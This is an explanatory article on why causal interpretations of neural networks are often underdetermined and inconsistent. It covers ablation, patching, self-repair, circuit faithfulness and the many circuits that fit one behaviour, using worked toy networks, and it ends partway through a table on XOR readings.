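# Why causal interpretations of neural networks are often underdetermined and inconsistent

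## What a causal claim about a feature says and how it is tested

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a sequence of layers. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can inspect all of these numbers, but they seldom explain an output in terms a person can use. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such explanations inside the network. Researchers change some part of the internal computation while the network runs and see what happens to the output. If the output changes as expected, they usually conclude that the part causes the behaviour.

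Such a conclusion is a causal interpretation of the network. It is underdetermined if the same experiments fit several incompatible interpretations equally well. It is inconsistent if the change that produces the behaviour on one input fails, or does something else, on another input that differs only in irrelevant ways. Both problems arise despite good instruments. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, and can measure and manipulate its parts with a precision that people who study the weather or economies never have. They still lack a simpler description that stays true to those facts.

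### Changing a network while it runs

A network small enough to run by hand will do to introduce the vocabulary. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = 2x_1, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

On input A, where $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 3)$, the hidden neurons take the values 2 and 4, and the output is 6. On input B, where $(x_1, x_2) = (2, 1)$, they take the values 4 and 3, and the output is 7.

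The pair $(h_1, h_2)$ is an *activation*, the vector of numbers a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. In a language model, a position is roughly a word or a piece of one in the text. A *component* is a part of the network's architecture, such as a neuron, a layer, or an attention head, which moves information between positions. A *feature* is a part of the activations that a researcher proposes as a unit with one meaning and one causal role. It may be a single neuron, a direction (a weighted combination of neurons such as $h_1 + h_2$), or a subspace that several directions span.

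Researchers look beyond single neurons because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they help represent several different concepts. Geiger and colleagues treat any way of dividing a network into features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an activation during a run, after which the rest of the network computes as usual. *Ablation* removes a part's contribution by setting the part to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with the one the network had on a different input. Steering adds a fixed vector, the *steering vector*, to the activations in order to push the output towards some behaviour. Here is each of them on input A:

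| Intervention on input A | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ablation of $h_1$, set to zero | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ablation of $h_1$, set to its average over A and B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Activation patching of $h_1$ from input B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Steering with the vector (1, 1) | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Ablating $h_1$ lowers the output by 2 when the reference value is zero and raises it by 1 when the reference value is the average. The contribution of $h_1$ therefore has a definite size only relative to the reference value the researcher chooses. In the last two rows, patching one neuron and steering both neurons give the same output of 8, so a reader could not tell from the output alone which intervention was made.

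### Circuits, dictionaries and algorithms

Real networks have thousands of neurons per layer, so researchers simplify them in several ways. One is to identify a *circuit*, a subset of components and connections that they claim carries out a behaviour. They usually test this by ablating everything outside the subset and checking whether the behaviour persists.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. The list is the *dictionary*. In symbols,

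$$\mathbf{a} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{b}$ a constant vector, the $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the dictionary's directions, and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero on any one input. Each direction is a candidate feature. Dictionaries usually contain more directions than the activation has dimensions, because of a hypothesis about *superposition*: the storage of more features than there are dimensions, as directions that overlap. This brings some freedom with it. Given the dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (2, 4) equals 2·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1), and it also equals 2·(1, 1) + 2·(0, 1). Both sums use two directions.

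A more ambitious explanation is that a network implements a particular algorithm. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if interventions on the algorithm and matching interventions on the network give matching outputs. An example from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that correctly adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum, then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, this algorithm computes 4 and then 9. On 4, 5, 6, it computes 9 and then 15. If we run the algorithm on 1, 3, 5 again but replace the partial sum 4 with the 9 from the other run, it returns 9 + 5 = 14.

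The researcher next guesses that some hidden state of the network corresponds to the partial sum, and makes the same swap there. While the network processes 1, 3, 5, the researcher sets that state to the value it had on 4, 5, 6. If the network outputs 14, that is some evidence for the guess. A network could also add correctly by starting with the last two numbers. If the chosen state carried their sum, the swap would bring over 5 + 6 = 11, and the output would be 1 + 11 = 12.

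This kind of swap is an interchange intervention: activation patching with a prediction from an algorithm attached. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swap interventions after which the network's output is the one the algorithm predicts. For $N$ swaps,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{network output after swap } k = \text{algorithm output after swap } k\big],$$

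where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If every input swaps only with itself, this is ordinary accuracy on the task. A network can score perfectly on the task and still have imperfect IIA, and the adder that starts at the wrong end does exactly that.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a neural network. The task takes two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is True when both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer correspond to the check on one pair and four to the check on the other. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to combine an input with a source for a single swap and 531,441 ways to combine it with two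 sources to swap both checks. The network and the algorithm agree in every case, and the paper's accompanying code confirms this.

Nobody arranges a trained network's neurons in advance, and inspecting the weights does not show whether the network implements the algorithm. The researcher therefore needs an *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-expresses activations so that chosen coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues report that, for the shapes task, training can find a rotation that works as an alignment map. In their construction, an activation value has a meaning in the algorithm only if some actual input produces it. A swap always inserts such values, but setting an activation to zero or adding a steering vector may produce a value that no input does.

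An abstraction also discards some of the network's detail. Another example from Geiger and colleagues is a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ and $x_1 + x_2$, and it outputs half their total. For 5 and 3, the neurons hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. To get from this network to the algorithm "check which number is larger, then return it", Geiger and colleagues ignore the neuron that holds the sum, merge the other two into a single variable, and merge that variable's many values into a yes or a no. These three operations are enough to build any alignment of this type.

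### What a reader takes from the claim, and what a cause requires

Suppose a research group reports that a feature causes a language model to answer in French. Most readers will take this to mean that nothing else in the activations would have passed the same tests (*uniqueness*). They will also assume that changing the feature alters the language of the answer and little else (*specificity*). They will expect the change to have the same effect on similar prompts, including ones the group never tried (*effect consistency*).

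Most philosophers of science now use James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, which requires none of this. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) describes interventionism as the dominant approach to explanation in philosophy of science. *Causal control and genetic causation* (Stegmann, 2014) quotes Woodward's 2010 definition. In paraphrase, X causes Y if, in at least some background circumstances, an intervention on X alone would change Y or the probability of its values.

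The word "alone" is the strict part of the definition. In Stegmann's example, striking a match is an intervention on whether the match is lit, and a fire follows. Pouring petrol over the whole matchbox and igniting it also lights the match, but this doesn't count because it starts a fire by other routes as well. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, a paper on causal claims about symptoms, sets out Woodward's full list of conditions. A proper intervention causes X, overrides the other causes of X, affects Y only through X, and is independent of anything that causes Y along another path. Patching a neuron overrides the neuron's usual causes perfectly, but it is much less certain that the patch affects the output only through the *feature*, since a polysemantic neuron takes part in several features and the patch changes its contribution to all of them.

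The rest of the definition is easy to satisfy. Bourrat (2021), in *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, reduces it to a minimal criterion under which C is a cause of E if at least one ideal intervention on C changes E. A feature would meet this criterion if one clean patch on one prompt changed the output. Stegmann points out that the definition also allows an effect to have more than one cause. For example, the lit match and the oxygen both cause the fire.

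### Rival explanations of the same evidence

*Underdetermination* means that the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations equally well. Several causes alone do not create underdetermination. In the small network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ both cause $y$, and both statements are true. By contrast, a network that adds three numbers may start with the first two or the last two. Checking its sums cannot reveal which, because both orders give the same total for every input. The two algorithms therefore belong to one *equivalence class*, the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Swap interventions can split the class if the researcher intervenes at the right place in the network. The Stanford AI Lab calls the number of possible alignments in current deep learning models "astronomically large".

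The answer to a question is *identifiable* if the available evidence and stated assumptions leave only one possibility, up to a stated set of equivalences. Suppose the question is which steering vector $(s_1, s_2)$ raises $y$ by 2 in the small network. Any vector with $s_1 + s_2 = 2$ does so on every input, including (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (5, −3), so the answer is not identifiable. If the network also has a second output, $z = h_1 - h_2$, and steering must leave $z$ unchanged, then $s_1 = s_2$ and only (1, 1) remains. If only the direction matters to the researcher, then (1, 1) and (2, 2) count as the same answer, and the vector is identifiable up to scale.

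An assumption can also produce a unique answer without a measurement, but the answer is then only as reliable as the assumption. For example, choosing the shortest vector with the required effect also gives (1, 1) without measuring $z$, but this agreement is a coincidence. If $z$ had been $h_1 - 3h_2$, the requirement to leave it unchanged would have selected (1.5, 0.5), while the shortest vector would still have been (1, 1).

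### Specificity and stability in causal explanation

Woodward's interest went well beyond the minimal criterion. He wanted to know why some causal relationships are better than others for explaining and controlling things, and the properties he singled out include specificity and stability. The demands on a feature come from the same interest in explanation and control.

Bourrat distinguishes two meanings of specificity. The first is range of influence, which is how many different changes in the effect a person can produce by varying the cause. A radio's tuning dial has a wide range of influence and its on/off switch a narrow one. The second is the ideal of one cause for one effect, which Bourrat illustrates with an enzyme that binds only one substrate. When interpretability researchers call an intervention specific, they generally mean it in the second sense, that the intervention changes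 the intended behaviour and little else. For example, on input A, steering with (1, 1) is more specific in this sense than patching $h_1$ from input B. Both raise $y$ by 2, but patching also raises the second output $z$ by 2, while steering leaves $z$ unchanged.

Range of influence matters for networks too, and Stegmann's discussion of DNA helps explain why. When a cell copies DNA, the new strand depends on both the old strand, which serves as the template, and an enzyme, the polymerase. If either is missing, no copy is made. But changing a base in the template changes the corresponding base in the copy, whereas the polymerase is, for this purpose, only present or absent. Similarly, if zeroing a network component breaks a behaviour, the component might determine which output the network produces, as the template does for the copy, or it might only need to be present, like the polymerase.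 Researchers can distinguish these cases by swapping in the component's values from other inputs and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

Stability concerns the circumstances in which a causal relationship continues to hold. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) contrasts two ways for Suzy to break a bottle. In the first, she throws a rock at it, and it would also have shattered at another time of day or ten feet to the right. In the second, she scratches her nose, and Billy throws the rock because he promised to do so if and only if she scratched. The shattering still depends on what Suzy did, but it would not if Billy had stayed at home. People hesitate over this second case. Some deny that the scratch was a cause, while others accept it as a cause but find the explanation poor. Woodward does not try to show that one of these reactions is correct. In a less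 contrived example from genetics, Bourrat compares the abnormalities behind Huntington's disease, which all carriers develop, with a mutation that causes malignant hyperthermia only under general anaesthesia.

For a feature in a language model, the background circumstances are mostly the rest of the prompt, and effect consistency is stability across prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways. An average effect can hide inconsistency. Blanchard and colleagues observe that two causal relationships can be equally strong on average while one holds throughout a population and the other holds strongly in some groups and not at all in the rest. For example, if the small network's output were $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$, adding 2 to $h_1$ would change the neurons from (2, 4) to (4, 4) on input A and leave the output at 4. On input B, it would change them from (4, 3) to (6, 3) and raise the output from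 4 to 6. The average effect would be +1, which occurs on neither input. IIA is also an average. A score of 100% means that every swap tested succeeded, but a score of 90% could mean that failures are scattered at random or that every swap fails on one kind of input.

Adding the missing condition to an unstable claim can sometimes make it more stable. For example, high cholesterol causes heart disease only when the cholesterol is low-density. The claim "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" is therefore more stable, although Blanchard and colleagues stress that it covers no additional cases. Similarly, a claim about a feature could specify the prompts on which the feature has its effect. This would make the claim more accurate but less impressive.

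### Three levels of claim, and two meanings of "stable"

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that causal interpretations often go beyond the evidence, and they sort claims by the evidence each needs. Observation alone can support only a claim of association between a component and a behaviour. For example, suppose we add a third neuron, $h_3 = h_1$, to the small network, with no connection to the output. It correlates with $y$ exactly as well as $h_1$ does. A probe, a small model trained to predict some property from activations, would perform equally well using $h_1$ or $h_3$, but patching $h_3$ would not change the output.

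Ablation and patching support claims about the effect of an intervention on some measure of behaviour over a set of prompts, such as the average change in a word's probability. The +1 in the $\max$ network is a claim of this kind, and it is correct as an average.

The most demanding claims are counterfactual. They are about what the output would have been for this same prompt under an intervention nobody has observed. Joshi and colleagues consider these claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A researcher can always rerun a network on the same prompt with an activation changed and read off the exact result, but that result is about a particular vector of numbers. "If the prompt's language had registered as French, the answer would have been in French" is about a concept, and to test it the researcher must already know which change to the activations amounts to a change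 in that concept. The experimenter knows this in a network like the hand-built one for the shapes task, but in a trained language model, finding it out is usually the purpose of the experiment.

The word "stable" has two meanings here. Woodward applies it to a relationship that holds as circumstances vary, which for a feature means effect consistency. In work on neural networks, it can also mean that researchers find the same feature again when they rerun the method with another random seed, dictionary size or dataset. This second property is the feature's *reproducibility*. A feature can have either property without the other. One training run of a sparse autoencoder may yield a direction that shifts the output the same way on every prompt, but the next run may not find it. It is also possible for every run to find a direction whose effect changes from one prompt to the next.

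## What ablation and patching miss when components are redundant

In a small network whose output is $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$, an input that sets both hidden neurons to 1 gives an output of 1. Setting either neuron alone to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other neuron still equals 1. The output falls to 0 only when both are set to zero. A researcher who ablates one neuron at a time will therefore measure no effect for either and may well conclude that neither matters, even though together they account for the whole output.

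This is *overdetermination*, in which an effect has several causes and each would have been enough alone. In the usual philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters, though either rock alone would have shattered it. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, describe a simple counterfactual account on which C causes E exactly when both occur and E would not have occurred without C. On that account, neither rock caused the bottle to shatter. Under Woodward's definition, $h_1$ does count as a cause, because intervening on it only has to make a difference in some background circumstances, such as $h_2 = 0$. But the researcher still has to think of setting $h_2$ to zero, and nothing in the single-ablation results suggests doing so.

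### Hidden causes and broken chains

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability research has adopted the counterfactual account without much discussion and predictably misses causes as a result. Two rocks seldom hit the same bottle at once, but all the neurons in a network layer act at the same time, and many have similar effects. As evidence of this redundancy, Mueller notes that engineers can prune networks, or train smaller copies of them, without losing much performance.

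Ablating components one at a time can miss important causes even when they are only partly redundant. Suppose two neurons, each at 1, both add 6 to a sum that starts at −3, and a logistic function maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The output is 0.9999 with both neurons, 0.953 with one and 0.047 with neither. Removing one neuron lowers the output by about 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 0.95. A method that tests each neuron separately and keeps only those with an effect above 0.1 would discard both.

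Neurons can be redundant even when they have different roles. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a third that predicts country names. On questions full of both kinds of term, either detector is enough, so ablating one has no visible effect. In a more varied set, some questions would contain only one kind, and ablating the detector for that kind would have a visible effect.

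In *preemption*, one cause is active and a second would take over if the first failed. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it first, but Billy's would have broken it had she missed. If the standby cause can fully replace the active one, removing the active cause leaves the output unchanged, and the researcher misses both. Mueller's claim that ordinary ablation finds the active cause and misses the standby is therefore true only if the standby is imperfect.

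Counterfactual dependence is not transitive, though people tend to read circuit diagrams as if it were. If B depends on A, and C depends on B, C may still not depend on A. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. A network with $b = a$ and $y = 1 - a + b$ has the same structure. When $a = 1$, both $b$ and $y$ equal 1. Setting $a$ to 0 changes $b$ to 0, and setting $b$ to 0 while $a$ stays at 1 changes $y$ to 0. But if we set $a$ to 0 and let the network compute the rest, $y = 1 - 0 + 0 = 1$, as before.

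The logician Joseph Halpern has shown that such a chain holds if A can bring about every value of B and every causal path from A to C runs through B. The boulder violates the second condition because it threatens the hiker directly as well as prompting the hiker to duck. Mueller expects neurons and attention heads to violate both conditions, because many neurons jointly set the value of B and the number of paths around B grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. The entire activation at a layer would be a proper bottleneck, but it is too coarse to explain much.

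Many circuit discovery methods keep a component only if ablating it changes the final output, so they can miss the early steps in a causal chain. Marks and colleagues published a circuit that the language model Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit included a layer-3 feature that promotes the next number, but showed no inputs to that feature. Mueller reran the method with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers in layer 0, sequences of numbers in layer 1, and increasing sequences in layer 2. It also contained features that respond to numbered citations, which may only reflect the texts in the sample. Keeping every local dependence makes the explanation more complete, but it soon becomes too long to read.

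### Self-repair in language models

Preemption occurs in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues studied how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task known as indirect object identification (IOI). Three "name mover" heads contribute much of the answer by copying her name to the output. The model's score for the right name normally exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing all three name movers reduces this margin only to 2.29, because eight backup heads raise their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

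In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they compared two measures of importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The *total effect* is the change in that score when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. They ablated each layer by inserting its outputs from 15 other prompts.

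The researchers expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the direct effect, because the damage should also disturb later layers. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more. Some late MLP layers (the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention layers) normally lower the preferred answer's score, but after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70% of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

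Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They ablated heads in several model families, using a million tokens of training text for the smaller models, and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

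Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, the repair more than made up for removing the head, and the model did better without it.

Part of the repair needs no backup at all. Before producing its scores, a language model divides the final activation by a measure of its overall size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the model divides by less and everything else counts for more. If the divisor goes from $S$ to $S'$, then for a head with no other components after it

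$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the score is 15, the lost contribution is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change of scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn against treating the figure as precise.

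Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less when the head is ablated. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that it does, and that "repair" is the wrong word for it. On their account, the later component already works against the earlier one in the intact network, and an ablation merely takes away what it was working against. They tested this on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers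 turned the core's true-or-false signal down gradually, from full strength ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral ($\lambda = 0$) to fully reversed ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later direction $r$ contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on in an emergency would stay flat and then jump. Most directions followed a straight line instead:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

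Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the direction's support for the verdict grew as the core's signal weakened. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B opposed the verdict by 2.1 units in the intact model and supported it by 3.9 after the researchers weakened and reversed the core's signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths reasonably well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model).

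Ahmad and colleagues studied one task with a one-word answer, and they chose the directions because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The linear relationship also fails beyond full reversal. But in the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same relationship, all with negative slopes. If their account holds elsewhere, a causal description of the intact network has to include the opposition from the start.

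### The choice of ablation and of score

The dose scale shows how much can depend on the replacement value. Suppose a core neuron equals 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. The neutral value is 4. Setting the neuron to zero moves it past 4 and past 3, four times as far from neutral as the false statement does. The researcher meant to remove the neuron's contribution and has in effect inserted a strong signal for "false", with a value that may lie outside the neuron's normal range. In general, replacing the activation with a value $v$ gives the dose

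$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the pair and $\Delta$ the counterpart's value minus the original value. Here is what two common ablations do to the true statement in two such pairs, if the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 4:

| Value on true statement | Value on false statement | Dose from setting to zero | Dose from setting to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
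| 5 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | −9 | −1 |

Mean ablation is neutral for the first pair but a complete reversal for the second. As Ahmad and colleagues point out, the data determines the strength of the intervention, and the experimenter can't control it.

Rushing and Nanda found that LayerNorm's effect depended on what replaced an ablated head's output. When they ablated one head in Pythia-160M, LayerNorm's rescaling amplified the remaining scores on 91% of tokens if they substituted outputs from other text, on 99% if they substituted the average, and on every token if they substituted zero. For another head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been contributing to it.

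The replacement value also affects what a circuit has to do to pass. Averaging a head's output over many IOI prompts preserves what those prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next. If the heads outside a circuit are set to that average, the circuit only has to choose between two names. An average over web text lacks that information, so the circuit must also determine that a name comes next.

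In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined this problem for scores of *faithfulness*, the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's performance. They found the scores highly sensitive to seemingly trivial changes in the ablation. According to the paper's online summary, more precise tests showed that the IOI circuit, and another for completing documentation in code, were much less faithful than their discoverers had reported. A set of prompts also has no single correct circuit, according to the summary, because the type of ablation determines the task and therefore the best circuit for it. This undermines the common practice of checking automated discovery methods by whether they recover the published circuits.

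An average score can also hide the prompts on which a circuit fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. The IOI and documentation circuits failed to match it even on harmless inputs from the task they were supposed to explain. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* describes a circuit that fails the test of *minimality*, which requires that a circuit contain no dispensable parts, but passes when the researcher divides the same components more finely. One would expect a finer division to expose more dispensable parts.

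### Circuits that change between runs

Even with a fixed type of ablation, automated discovery may return a different circuit each time. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate with a variance. They compared circuits for the same model and task using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. One of their tasks, "greater-than", requires the model to produce a number larger than a number given in the prompt.

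| Model | Task | Average overlap (Jaccard) | Average circuit error | Variation of the error, relative to its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Greater-than | 0.64 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 0.88 | 0.16 | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IOI | 0.74 | 0.18 | 10% |
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.89 | 0.01 | 40% |

If two circuits have 100 connections each, an overlap of 0.64 means they share about 78 and each has about 22 the other lacks. At an overlap of 0.89, each has about six the other lacks. The lowest overlap in the table occurs where the error is almost constant, so a researcher who looked only at the error would have no reason to suspect that the circuits differed. Redundancy would produce this pattern, since a method could include either of two interchangeable connections and score the same. Noise would also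 produce it if many connections have effects close to the cut-off for inclusion. The 40% for GPT-2 small is less alarming than it looks because the average error there is tiny.

Researchers often replace exact ablation with a faster gradient-based approximation. Méloux and colleagues found that the approximate effects were generally smaller than the exact ones but varied more relative to their size.

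### Joint removal, insertion and their cost

Single ablations are still useful despite these problems. Rushing and Nanda note that circuit discovery only needs to sort components into important and unimportant. Importance is very unevenly distributed, so a component that loses part of its measured effect to self-repair will usually still stand out, and mistakes should mostly concern borderline cases. But the masking can be large, since removing all three name movers reduced the margin by only 11%. Mueller also objects to treating the missed causes as minor, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the omissions would then consistently fall on those kinds.

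One remedy is to test for sufficiency as well as necessity. A researcher can remove a component's contribution where the behaviour occurs, and can also insert the component's active value where the behaviour doesn't occur. Mueller recommends doing both. The table compares the network from the start of this section with one that computes the minimum, so that it needs both neurons:

| Intervention | Change in $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$ | Change in $y = \min(h_1, h_2)$ |
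|---|---|---|
| Set $h_1$ to 0 when both are 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Set both to 0 when both are 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Set $h_1$ to 1 when both are 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Set both to 1 when both are 0 | +1 | +1 |

Removing neurons one at a time misses the redundant ones, while one-at-a-time insertion misses neurons that only work together. Using both methods finds every cause in these two networks, but isn't guaranteed to in larger ones, where a behaviour may need any one of several components together with another.

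The other remedy is to remove several components at once, but there are usually too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets of any size. Exhaustive search is realistic only in very small networks, where it can find many circuits that all pass perfectly. Mueller suggests greedy search, which adds one component at a time according to its measured effect. But greedy ablation cannot choose its first neuron in the $\max$ network, because both neurons have a measured effect of zero.

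Gong and colleagues narrow the search by starting from components the researcher has already identified. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures the effect of ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the known heads, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. They also prove that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. For example, in the $\max$ network with $h_1 = 2$, $h_2 = 1$ and an unconnected third neuron $h_3 = 1$, ablating or slightly changing either $h_2$ or $h_3$ has no effect. Once $h_1$ is removed, ablating $h_2$ lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating $h_3$ still has no effect.

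For the IOI circuit, this requires 284 evaluations of the model on the prompt set, two for reference and two for each of the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. The ranking depends on knowing which heads to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, at similar depths and with similar damage to the model, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance.

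The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. The method's rankings correlated positively with separate measurements of repair in eleven of twelve further cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method selected improved the circuit more than random heads did, but in three of those models the next-strongest heads of the same type did at least as well.

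The method suits preemption better than overdetermination because it needs known heads to remove. If two components mask each other completely and no earlier experiment has found either, the method has no known part of the circuit to start from.

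## Many circuits and many algorithms for one behaviour

Unlike conditional co-ablation, an exhaustive search doesn't need to start from a known part of the circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They then searched exhaustively through the candidate explanations and found that many passed the field's own tests.

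### Two strategies and their tests

Researchers can find a circuit first and then interpret it, or choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network.

In the circuit-first strategy, the researcher deletes part of the network and measures the *circuit error*, which is how often the remaining part gives a different answer from the full network. A Boolean function of two variables has only four possible inputs, so a circuit with zero error agrees with the network on all four. The researcher then gives each neuron in the circuit a logical role, which requires a mapping from the neuron's real-number values to 0 or 1. The mapping is *consistent* if translating a neuron's inputs into 0s and 1s and applying the proposed logic gate gives the same answer as letting the neuron compute and then translating its output.

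In the algorithm-first strategy, the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm, such as "compute the OR and the AND of the inputs, and return 1 if the OR is 1 and the AND is 0". They then choose parts of the network to stand for the OR and the AND, and score the choice by its IIA. A mapping with a perfect score is minimal if dropping any neuron from it lowers the score.

### One network, tens of thousands of explanations

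The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. It has 18 connections, so there are 262,144 ways to choose which to keep and which to delete.

The circuit-first strategy found 85 circuits with zero error. Each had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, giving about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs, all of which passed the strategy's tests perfectly. For the algorithm-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings in total.

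The same neuron can have different jobs in different readings. For one circuit in another small network, the paper lists 24 readings. One treats a certain neuron as a NAND gate, which outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1, and another treats it as a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 0. That network had 59 circuits and 114,230 readings in total.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how this can happen:

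$$h_1 = 2 - x_1 - x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y = \min(h_1, h_2).$$

It computes XOR, and each hidden neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2. To turn these into logic, we have to decide whether the middle value counts as 0 or as 1. The first reading puts the cutoff at 0.5 and the second puts it at 1.5:

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | First reading: $h_1$ is NAND, $h_2$ is OR, $y$ is their AND | Second reading: $h_1$ is NOR, $h_2$ is AND, $y$ is their NOR |
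|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 0 |

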